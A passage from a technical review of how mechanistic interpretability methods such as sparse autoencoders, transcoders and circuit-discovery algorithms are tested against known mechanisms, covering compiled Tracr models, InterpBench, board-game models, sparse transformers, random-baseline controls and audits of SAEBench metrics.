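3. It translates each operation into an MLP or attention block, using a library of blocks that people designed by hand.
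4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after those it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled model for this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the running share, so anyone can look up which component computes what. Even so, Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit for this program depends on the kind of ablation.

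Compiled weights are far simpler than trained ones. Most are zero, and no two variables share a direction, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to translate compiled weights back into programs. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

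Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained the compressed model to match both the final output and the output of every layer. The model that counts "x" tokens shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A model that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. The original model stored each number's target position as one of several separate directions, while the compressed model seems to have stored it as a quantity along a single direction. The program therefore no longer exactly described the model's mechanism, even though the training had penalised differences in layer outputs.

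Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement. A method that can't find a mechanism in such simple weights is suspect, but finding it is only weak evidence that the method will work on a model trained on text.

### Training a model around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, keep the compiled program but train a new network to carry it out. Their collection has 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP layer in the new network, then train with three losses:

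- The behaviour loss requires correct answers on ordinary inputs.
- The interchange loss uses two inputs. The program and the network both run on the first, but one step of the program, and the component assigned to it, take their values from the second. The two outputs must still match.
- The strictness loss makes the same kind of swap in a component with no assigned step. The answer must not change.

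If the first input to the "x"-counting program is "acac" and the second is "xxxx", replacing the first input's marks with the second's changes the program's final output from 0 to 1. The same replacement must therefore have the same effect in the network.

Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit affected the answer under an earlier version of this training, which had no strictness loss. With the loss added, they trained the main models until both kinds of swap gave the required result on every validation input. The resulting weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

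When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation, some components outside the intended circuit affected the output. The strictness loss allows an unused component to add a constant, and zeroing the component removes that constant. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely true, though they regard zero ablation as unreliable.

They used 16 of the models to compare circuit-discovery algorithms. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. Earlier comparisons, based mostly on circuits found by people, had not shown a clear difference between the two. EAP with integrated gradients did about as well as ACDC, but plain EAP did poorly.

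The way the models were made may partly explain this ranking. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training had pushed the swaps to perfect accuracy, and small gradients put methods like plain EAP at a disadvantage. A gradient method could therefore fail on InterpBench for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary models. This weakens the claim by Gupta and colleagues that a method which fails on InterpBench will also fail on large language models.

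Even when the circuit is known, faithfulness scores sometimes rank a worse circuit above it, as Geng and colleagues found with the InterpBench reference.

InterpBench has so far been of little use for testing SAEs. Gupta and colleagues judged that its models have too few features for a meaningful test because each performs only one task. Its ground truth also identifies only whole heads and MLP layers, not the directions inside them that carry a variable.

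The models are better suited to checking verbal explanations. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, labelled 163 components in 84 of the models by tracing each component back to its model's program. They then had AI agents experiment on the components and explain them. The best agent at assigning each component one of five roles got 79% right, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role. The best agent at describing whole tasks got 83% right. Describing single components in writing was harder, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1, even though the average circuit had fewer than two components.

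### Board games

In a board game, the rules determine the position after any list of moves. Tracking the position therefore helps a model predict legal moves, and researchers can compare the model's features with the real board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced an Othello model trained only on lists of moves. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used this model and a similar one trained on 16 million human chess games. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Linear probes can read the position from the activations of both models.

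Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game. As an answer key, they listed properties such as "there is a white knight on f3". For chess, the list included 768 properties of this kind, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, as well as strategic properties such as pins. They scored the SAEs in two ways.

Coverage takes the single SAE feature that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores:

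$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of properties, and $\phi_{i,t}$ counts feature $i$ as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. Suppose 100 positions have a white knight on f3, and a feature is on in 80 positions, 60 of which have that knight. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6, so its F1 score is 0.67.

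Board reconstruction lets several features represent the same property. It first selects the features that indicate a property with at least 95% precision on 1,000 games. On another 1,000 games, it predicts that the property is present whenever any of those features fires, then compares the predicted board with the real one. An SAE that splits the knight on f3 into five features, one for each common opening, could score well on reconstruction but badly on coverage.

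Low scores are hard to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* cites a 2024 report by Robert Huben in which SAEs found only 9 of 180 board-state features in the Othello model. The SAEs may have missed features that the model uses, or the model may represent the board with different features from those on the list. Karvonen and colleagues show a chess feature that detects a knight on f3 belonging to the player about to move. If the model tracks pieces by whose turn it is rather than by color, a good SAE would score lower for lacking a "white knight on f3" feature that the model doesn't use. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions.

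The activations may also be a poor substitute for those of a language model. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that dictionary features in an Othello model are much less sparse than those in language models. In the late MLP layers, the number of active features came close to the model's 128 dimensions. An SAE's directions are much less constrained when so many features are active.

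Both scores test whether a feature marks a fact about the board, not whether the model uses the feature to choose a move. The rules of chess would also allow a causal test. If the model uses the feature for a knight on f3, ablating that feature should make the knight's moves less likely without affecting the other pieces' moves.

### Partial keys in real language models

Nobody has a full key for GPT-2, but the IOI circuit gives a fairly detailed account of how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, use this account to choose three attributes of each prompt: the name that should come next (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two appears first. They then compute a feature for each value of each attribute. The feature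 for Mary as the correct name is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activation of a component in the circuit and IO is the indirect object, the correct name. This is the average activation on prompts where Mary is correct, minus the average on all prompts. Adding the overall average and the three features for a prompt's attributes gives an approximation of its activation. Makelov and colleagues call the set of features a supervised dictionary and use it as a standard for SAEs.

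They apply three tests. In the first, they replace the circuit's activations with their reconstructions and measure how much of the model's preference for the correct name remains. They also remove the reconstructions, leaving only the average and the error, and check whether the preference disappears. In the second, they change one attribute. To replace Mary with Anna in the supervised dictionary, they subtract Mary's feature, add Anna's, and check whether the model makes the same prediction as when they patch in the activation from a real prompt with Anna. In the third, they look for SAE features whose firing matches an attribute.

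An SAE could have a separate feature for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all. Swapping one feature for another would then produce any prompt's activation perfectly, but it would overwrite all three attributes at once. To guard against this, Makelov and colleagues also measure how much of the reconstruction each edit removes.

The results depended heavily on how they trained the SAE. Standard SAEs trained on IOI prompts passed the reconstruction test but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at edits that replaced one feature with another. Gated and TopK SAEs, also trained on IOI prompts, came close to the supervised dictionary, mainly when the procedure could choose any active features for the edit and less when it had to choose those that best matched the attribute. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did badly at both reconstruction and editing.

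The SAEs that gave good results were trained only on the task in question, and the TopK version had exactly three active features, the same number as the attributes. SAEs for explaining ordinary behaviour can't have these advantages. However, an SAE with randomly chosen, frozen decoder directions did significantly worse on the same edits, so the trained SAEs had learned something relevant.

The supervised dictionary is also not a true answer key, because it shows that certain directions carry the chosen attributes and can control them, but not that GPT-2 uses each direction as a unit. Makelov and colleagues identify their choice of attributes as the central limitation.

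#### Scaling the method up

*SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automates the search for places to build such dictionaries, so researchers don't need to know the circuit beforehand. For each attribute, Venhoff and colleagues take pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute and use attribution patching to find the most important connections between attention heads. They then compute supervised features at those connections from 10,000 prompts and compare them with publicly available SAEs.

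On the IOI task in GPT-2, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for both necessity and sufficiency, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features, did worse. Even edits that changed 16 SAE features mostly failed to change the repeated name or the order of the names.

They also tested an induction task, in which the model continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 for necessity and sufficiency, and more than 80% of their edits succeeded. In Gemma-2-2B, edits that changed 16 SAE features succeeded 40–50% of the time. Edits that changed only two features succeeded 25% of the time with an SAE of about 65,000 features and roughly 5% of the time with one of about 16,000.

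These results probably understate what the SAEs can do. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, but the test applies them to the outputs of attention heads. Venhoff and colleagues select the active SAE features that align best with a head's output, then recalculate their strengths by least squares. If an edit fails, the fault may lie in this conversion rather than in the SAE. The supervised dictionary, by contrast, consists of averages taken from the head outputs being tested.

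Using the method to judge attributions is also somewhat circular, because attribution patching determines which locations the key includes. If it badly underestimates a location's effect, the key will omit that location. Venhoff and colleagues reduce this risk by ablating the selected connections and keeping only groups with a large measured effect, but this can't recover connections they never selected.

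### Models with few connections

Another approach is to train a language model that people can read directly. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

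They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average over the training data. This is a stricter test than averaging over the task's own prompts, because the circuit must also supply the information that those prompts share. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss. Ablating a circuit severely damaged performance on its task.

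The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task.

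The strongest evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether a list is closed with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole context and produces two closing brackets, as a nested list needs, when the average is high. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list of 10 tokens. If the circuit is correct, the model should close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues found that the intact model does make this error, which a wrong circuit would have been unlikely to predict. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests, but doesn't establish, that they use a similar method.

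Nobody chose these mechanisms in advance, so the answer key is still a human interpretation, although of a much simpler network. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They found that some nodes had additional meanings outside the task. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

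Gao and colleagues describe weight-sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with linear maps that translate between the two sets of activations. Researchers could then use the sparse model to explain the dense one, but it would be another replacement model, and its agreement with the original would need the same tests as a transcoder's.

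### Eight active neurons per layer

*Sparse Transformer*, by Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina, makes the activations sparse instead of the weights. Their model has five layers and learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the largest activations stay on at each token:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\bigr)$$

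The output is a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. An SAE is meant to recover this kind of sum, so the neurons can serve as ground truth in a model that processes real text.

The researchers trained 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity. According to the trend they fitted, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 raises the loss only slightly if the layer becomes about 2.3 times as wide. A dense model with the same loss as their main model needs only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many.

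The sparse neurons are much easier to label. Across 100 random neurons, the average AutoInterp score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for the dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would give 0.5. The same-width comparison shows that most of the gain comes from sparsity, not from having more neurons.

#### Circuits for single predictions

The model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". When the researchers zeroed all the neurons outside a circuit of 11, the model kept 96% of that probability. Zeroing the circuit instead reduced the probability to a fifth of its normal value, while zeroing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. One neuron in the circuit responds to a character's hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely.

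They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12. Some of these circuits were clearly not the only way the model could produce the answer. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the probability intact.

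These circuits are small partly because they cover only the MLP neurons, with the attention heads left in place. The researchers also chose and scored each circuit on the same single prompt, so a circuit that preserves the prediction there may not explain how the model handles similar sentences.

#### Recovering the neurons

To test feature recovery, the researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third of the five layers. Each had 8,192 features with eight active, matching the layer. For every neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was most similar to the neuron's own. The average cosine was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The nearest of 8,192 random directions in this 256-dimensional space would have a cosine of about 0.24, so both methods did better than chance. But at a cosine of 0.709, about half of the learned vector's squared length is orthogonal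 to the neuron's vector, and at 0.465 nearly four fifths is.

This comparison seems to favour the transcoder, because the layer has the same form as a transcoder. Both read an input through a set of directions, keep the eight largest results and add up the corresponding output vectors. A perfect transcoder would simply be a copy of the layer. The researchers reply that the test suits SAEs too, since the outputs are exactly the sparse sums that SAEs assume. They also repeated it with sparsity rules that don't match the layer's:

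| Sparsity rule | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder's advantage therefore doesn't depend on an exact match. But every version of the transcoder is, like the real layer, a single sparse layer that reads and writes along fixed directions. An ordinary model's MLP layer is dense, and if several of its neurons jointly compute one feature, there may be no sparse layer to copy. The result is good evidence that transcoders find a sparse layer's units better than SAEs do, but weaker evidence about dense layers.

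The researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 ordinary neurons to imitate the 8,192 sparse ones, which forced each dense neuron to combine many sparse ones. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical dense neuron's associations. This layer could support a harder test, because an SAE or transcoder trained on it would have to separate these combinations, but the researchers report no such test. The sparse neurons would also be a less certain guide to the dense layer's mechanism, because a network can reproduce a result while storing it differently, as the compressed sorting model did.

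#### Whether the neurons are the right units

The answer key is correct only if the neurons are the features. They are features in the sense that the layer's output is, by construction, a sum of their vectors. The output of a dense MLP layer is also such a sum, with many more terms, but few researchers would accept its neurons as true features for that reason alone.

The case for the sparse neurons therefore depends on their interpretability, which is supported by an AutoInterp score and an inspection of 20 random neurons. This evidence shows that the neurons mark recognisable patterns in text, but not that later layers use each neuron separately. If two neurons nearly always fire together and later layers use only their sum, the sum is arguably the real unit. An SAE that learned one feature for the pair would lose points even though it described the computation better.

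Researchers could check this by ablating each neuron of such a pair separately and then both together, to see whether the two ever affect later layers differently. The test also compares only directions. An attribution also depends on when a feature fires and what it affects, and researchers could use the known neurons to score both.

### Why ordinary language models lack a key

Researchers could use circuits that people found by hand, such as the IOI circuit, in place of a known mechanism, but nobody has confirmed that these circuits are complete or correct. Lindner and colleagues note that even a careful account of how small attention-only transformers learn from context later needed revision. If a new method found a real component missing from a published circuit, scoring the method against that circuit would count the finding as an error. An AI agent might also repeat what it had read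 about a published circuit instead of investigating it, which is why Khan and colleagues excluded IOI from their benchmark.

Redundancy makes it unclear what a complete answer key should contain. The IOI circuit includes eight backup heads that can copy the correct name to the output. Besides listing the parts that matter, the key would have to specify whether a backup head counts as part of the mechanism when it does nothing on a normal run, and what it does after each possible ablation.

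The right unit for describing a mechanism is also in dispute. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse part of a model's computational graph, but the graph's nodes depend on whether the model is described in terms of neurons or SAE features. Their neuron circuits for an ordinary Llama model were compact enough to make neurons a serious candidate. Using neurons as the answer key may penalise an SAE for grouping them correctly, while using SAE features assumes what the test is meant to establish.

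Putting a known mechanism into the model avoids these disputes, but it changes the model. Tracr removes superposition, the training behind InterpBench leaves unusually small gradients, and sparse models need many more neurons or weights to reach the same ability. Gupta and colleagues suggest training models that each contain many circuits, with the steps assigned to directions inside a component instead of whole heads. This would give SAEs known directions to recover. It would also give the network more room to compute the same answers in unplanned ways, so researchers would have to check again, with many more interventions, that the model uses the intended mechanism.

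## Random baselines and audits of the benchmarks

Researchers usually judge SAEs for ordinary language models by indirect scores such as AutoInterp and RAVEL. One way to check a score is to apply it to a dictionary that should fail, such as one made of random directions. If the random dictionary scores as well as the trained one, a high score is no evidence that the trained dictionary has found the model's features. The trained dictionary may still have learned something that the score doesn't detect.

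This kind of null test works only if the baseline is meaningless, but some of the best-known random baselines for SAEs have learned a good deal.

### Freezing parts of the SAE

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, together with three kinds of partly random SAE:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
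- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a frozen encoder, the input pattern that each feature responds to is random. Training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main results come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features out of 73,728. The best baseline scored 0.87 on AutoInterp, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. On sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept, such as the language of a text, from a single SAE feature, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. On RAVEL, which tests causal editing, the baseline scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

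No single baseline achieved all three scores. The table shows the BatchTopK results, averaged over three seeds.

| | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
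| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Only the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing in Gemma, and its directions are far from random. A direction $d$ of length 1 that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point $r$ can be

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. The cosine between $d$ and $u$ is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can bring a soft-frozen feature much closer to a useful direction than chance would. Several features can get closer still, because their random parts point in different directions and partly cancel. If four features all lean towards $u$ in this way and fire equally strongly, the cosine between their sum and $u$ is

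$$\frac{4 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(4 \times 0.6)^2 + 4 \times 0.8^2}} \approx 0.83$$

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting point lying within a cosine of 0.8 of a given true feature is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE is very unlikely to align with real features beyond chance. But the calculation rules out only an exact match, and the SAE's decoder vectors can still easily reach a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature.

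The tests with tighter limits are more convincing. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its initial value, so its cosine similarity with any direction orthogonal to that value could not exceed about 0.31. The editing score still fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. Editing seems to tolerate very inaccurate decoder directions, at least when the encoder is trained without such a limit.

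The fully frozen versions did worse, with editing scores of 0.55 for the frozen decoder and 0.64 for the frozen encoder. The editing score averages how well an edit changes the intended attribute and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain and the frozen encoder nearly two thirds. Learned directions clearly matter at this layer, but random firing patterns do surprisingly well. A likely reason is that *RAVEL* learns which features to copy, and a good choice among 73,728 features can make up for poor individual ones.

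One of the frozen Llama SAEs had collapsed. It explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, close to the 0.527 of the trained SAE of the same type. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. These near-ties show that the editing test detected very little in either case, so they are poor evidence about the SAEs.

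Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across both models. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Tests with three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs goes too far. But the gaps on AutoInterp and probing are small enough that a high score on either is weak evidence of real features. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs. They have not run the baselines on transcoders.

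### Scores that ignore the decoder

AutoInterp and sparse probing depend only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn what these metrics measure. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, but about 30% of the features still scored above 0.7 on AutoInterp, where guessing would score 0.5.

Chanin shows the problem more directly by using a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B and two controls. One control had a shuffled decoder, so each feature kept its firing pattern but got another feature's direction. The other had entirely random weights, with a threshold that kept the usual number of features active.

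| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (five features) | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| AutoInterp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| *RAVEL* | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling an SAE's decoder directions among its features would make nearly every attribution wrong, because attributions depend on those directions. For example, the feature for words about returning still fires on "return", but its decoder direction now belongs to an unrelated feature. AutoInterp and probing scores hardly change after the shuffle, so even a perfect score on either is not evidence that an attribution is correct.

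Better versions of AutoInterp can have the same limitation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) removed the written label. They showed an evaluator four excerpts that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and asked which was the odd one out. People were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and a language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.83. This method avoids badly written labels but still uses only the feature's activations.

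### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another null test is to train an SAE normally on a language model with random weights. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Thomas Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which found that SAEs produce features even for models that have learned nothing. A random transformer still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can have a feature that fires on a particular word. The feature's label may describe the text correctly even though the model has learned no mechanism to explain.

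*SAEBench* ran this control on Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model generally scored significantly higher than SAEs for the random one, except on targeted probe perturbation. This is good evidence that most of the scores reflect something the model learned. But a trained model also represents more concepts for an SAE to pick up, which would raise the scores even if the SAE divided the activations into the wrong parts. The paper also advises caution about this comparison because its measures are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model.

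### Two measures based on ablation

*SAEBench* has eight evaluations, including reconstruction, AutoInterp, probing, *RAVEL* and a test for absorption. Two others ablate SAE features and measure the effect on a classifier.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates a debiasing method called SHIFT. For example, researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers then ablate the SAE features most associated with gender and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

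$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the ablation, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the profession directly. If these are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the ablation has closed half the gap and the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each class, such as each profession. Researchers ablate the features most relevant to one class and measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is the loss for that class's classifier minus the average loss for the others. If ablating the nurse features lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by an average of 5, the score is 0.15.

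Neither SCR nor TPP measures the language model's output, so even if both worked perfectly, they would show that the SAE separates two concepts but not that the model's later layers use either one.

### An audit of the scores

Chanin's audit tests whether a score gives the same result when repeated, improves as the SAE trains, and agrees with the truth when the true features are known.

To measure repeatability, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of those scores. If two SAEs are equally good and each is scored once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ comes from only five runs, the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 (from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom) instead of the usual 1.96. A difference is therefore reliable only if it exceeds

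$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For AutoInterp on 1,000 features, $s$ was 0.004, so the threshold is 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues used only 200 features per SAE. Chanin also used 200 in the control experiment above and found a standard deviation of 0.010, which gives a threshold of about 0.04. By that standard, the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found between the trained SAE and the baseline could be noise. The comparison is rough because the SAEs and test excerpts differ, and Chanin estimated the 0.010 from only three runs. But it suggests that Korznikov and colleagues' AutoInterp scores can't show whether the trained SAE is better than the baseline.

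Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on activations from the *SynthSAEBench* generator, whose true features are known, and adapted the probing, SCR and TPP tests to compare scores with those features. This comparison excludes AutoInterp and *RAVEL* because they need real text. In the table, the number after SCR or TPP is how many features the test ablates, and the last column gives the rank correlation between the score and how closely the SAE's directions match the true ones.

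| Measure | Smallest reliable difference | As training continues | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.012–0.035 | rises | 0.48 to 0.87 |
| *RAVEL* | 0.004 | rises | not testable |
| AutoInterp | 0.016 | rises | not testable |
| SCR, 10 | 0.031 | falls for two of four SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 | 0.086 | falls for all four | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 | 0.039 | rises | −0.03 |
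| TPP, 500 | 0.039 | falls for all four | 0.60 |

TPP fails at its standard setting of 10 features. The audited SAE's average score was 0.025, below the smallest reliable difference, and the scores did not correlate with the quality of the synthetic SAEs. With 500 features, the scores correlated well with quality, but the correlation was even higher (0.71) on a control task about features that the SAEs were too small to learn. TPP therefore seems to respond to something other than how well the SAE represents the concepts being tested.

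SCR looks acceptable with 10 features but is badly misleading with 500, where better SAEs get lower scores. Even with 10, it ranked a perfect dictionary, made from the true features themselves, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. One possible explanation, which Chanin doesn't test, is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two features for the spurious concept, so ablating 10 also removes features that the classifier needs. A worse SAE that spreads the concept over ten features would lose fewer of those. The correlation for 10 features also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed the generator's settings, but each of those tests had only five trained SAEs, so part of that range is probably chance.

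Chanin rates sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing, as the most reliable measure. It uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation. Differences of 0.004–0.008 in its score are reliable, and it separated the four SAEs more clearly than any other measure except reconstruction. But its score was 0.881 both before and after Chanin shuffled the decoder. The most reliable benchmark in the suite therefore tests whether features mark concepts but does not measure their effects. *RAVEL* does test effects, and its main score was also highly repeatable, although a good score can depend on thousands of features at once.

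Even the better measures did not reliably detect small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores differed between variants clearly more than chance would explain. Four of these were reconstruction scores, two came from sae-probes and one came from RAVEL. On most of the other scores, a ranking based on one training run per variant would largely reflect the choice of seed.

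### Whether a second SAE finds the same features

Another check, reproducibility, requires no labels or known features. If a feature is a real unit of the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should probably find it too.

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained from different random starts, shared only about 30% of their features. Lim and colleagues ran their own test on Pythia-70M with TopK SAEs of 8,192 features. For each sparsity level, they trained three SAEs on the same text in the same order, varying only the random start. They called a feature stable if each of the other two SAEs had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

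After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Most features in the SAE with 256 active hardly ever fired, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable. Pythia-70M's activation vector has just 512 entries, and an SAE that can use 256 directions at once has many ways to reconstruct it.

The matches were mostly genuine. With 64 or 128 active features, matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations. The next most similar feature in the other SAE had a correlation close to zero.

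Lim and colleagues also tested whether statistics from a single SAE could predict which features are stable. Features with many close neighbours were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to their expectation. Closeness to neighbours predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency. Six such statistics together reached 0.869. A researcher with only one SAE could use them to identify features that a second SAE would probably lack.

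The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted two features as a match only if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions, and they allowed each feature only one match.

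| Gemma-2-2B, features matching the 500-million-token SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Even the 5-million-token SAEs were only modestly worse than the large ones at reconstruction, and the 50-million-token SAEs were very close. So reconstruction can be nearly as good as it will get while most of the features are still changing.

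These percentages may even make the small SAEs look better than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both SAEs, such as feature 1507 in each. This would rarely happen by chance among thousands of features, so the two SAEs probably began from the same random directions. Part of their similarity would then come from the shared start. Comparing two 500-million-token SAEs with different starts would give a baseline for how much agreement to expect.

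### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that many SAE features are more stable than such results suggest. They assume that a model's activations are built from a fixed set of "atoms", with at most $K$ active at a time and directions distinct enough that the activations determine which atoms are present. They prove that if the atoms also occur in varied enough combinations, they form the only efficient dictionary. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least $2K$ features at once.

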